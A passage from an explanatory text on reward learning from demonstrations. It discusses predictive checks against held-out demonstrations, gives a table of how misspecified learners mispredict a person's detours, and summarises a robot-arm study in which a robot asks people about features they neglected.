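A learner can also compare its predictions with demonstrations set aside for testing. Trinh and colleagues' held-out rule checks only whether the learned policy takes the same action as the demonstrator. A better check compares the predicted frequency of each of the demonstrator's actions with the actual frequency. The next table applies this check to four of the errors above, using the cost that each learner infers.

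| Error | True cost | Learned cost | Detours from the place already seen | Detours from the other place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learner assumes β = 0.3 | 4 | 8 | 82% predicted, 73% actual | 65% predicted, 12% actual |
| Cost of 4 not on the list | 4 | 2 | 27% predicted, 73% actual | 2% predicted, 12% actual |
| Garden not among the features | 4 | 8 | 99% predicted, 99% actual | 88% predicted, 12% actual |
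| Person doesn't know the way round from B | 8 | 1 | 1% predicted, 0% actual | 12% predicted, 99% actual |

The place already seen is A in the first three rows and B in the last. New journeys from that place would expose the first two errors. In the first row, for example, 146 detours in 200 journeys is more than three standard deviations below the predicted number. New journeys from there would not expose the other two errors, because the wrong cost reproduces the person's behaviour there almost perfectly, but a few journeys from the other place would make them obvious.

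A random sample of past demonstrations is therefore a weak test if they all came from similar situations. Holding back demonstrations from the situations that differ most from the rest would be a better test. A predictive check also needs enough data, so it could not have helped the learner that assumed $\beta = 3$, which stopped after one journey.

When a check fails, the designer can widen the set of explanations by adding features, possible costs or a list of options that the person may have overlooked. This helps only if the designer thinks of the right addition, and a wider set usually requires more demonstrations. If the set includes every possible planner, the learner again faces the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

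### Asking about suspected gaps

The learner can also ask the person directly. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider someone who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't mind how close it gets to the laptop, or does mind but was too busy with the cup to show it.

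Merker and colleagues give each feature its own rationality coefficient:

$$P(\tau \mid w, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i w_i \phi_i(\tau)\Big),$$

where $\tau$ is a trajectory and $\phi_i(\tau)$ is the total of feature $i$ along it. If $\beta_i$ is zero, the demonstrations contain no information about $w_i$. To find such features, the robot measures how much each one varies between demonstrations. People tend to keep a feature within a narrow range when they are paying attention to it. The robot compares the variation with simulations in which a policy either optimises the feature or ignores it, then names the features it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. When it learns from these, it gives a high $\beta_i$ to the features it asked about and a low one to the rest.

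In simulations of a robot arm with four relevant features, the robot started with ten trajectories that neglected one or two of them. It recovered the true reward faster by asking about the features it had identified as neglected than by asking about random ones. Merker and colleagues then tested the questions on 12 people with a real arm. When the robot named the neglected feature before the person gave new demonstrations, the normalised reward rose by 0.021 on average. The reward fell by 0.018 when the robot asked for demonstrations without saying why, and by 0.016 when the robot first showed what it had learned so far. The differences were statistically significant but small. The robot always named the right feature in this experiment, so Merker and colleagues did not test with people whether it can find that feature by itself.

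The method returns one set of weights, not a posterior, so it does not by itself indicate when to stop. Its test for neglected features could still be useful before a learner treats its demonstrations as sufficient, because it checks for a problem that a posterior with a single $\beta$ for all features does not account for. But the robot can ask only about features on a list that a designer or a language model wrote in advance, so on the red-tile map it would never ask about the garden.
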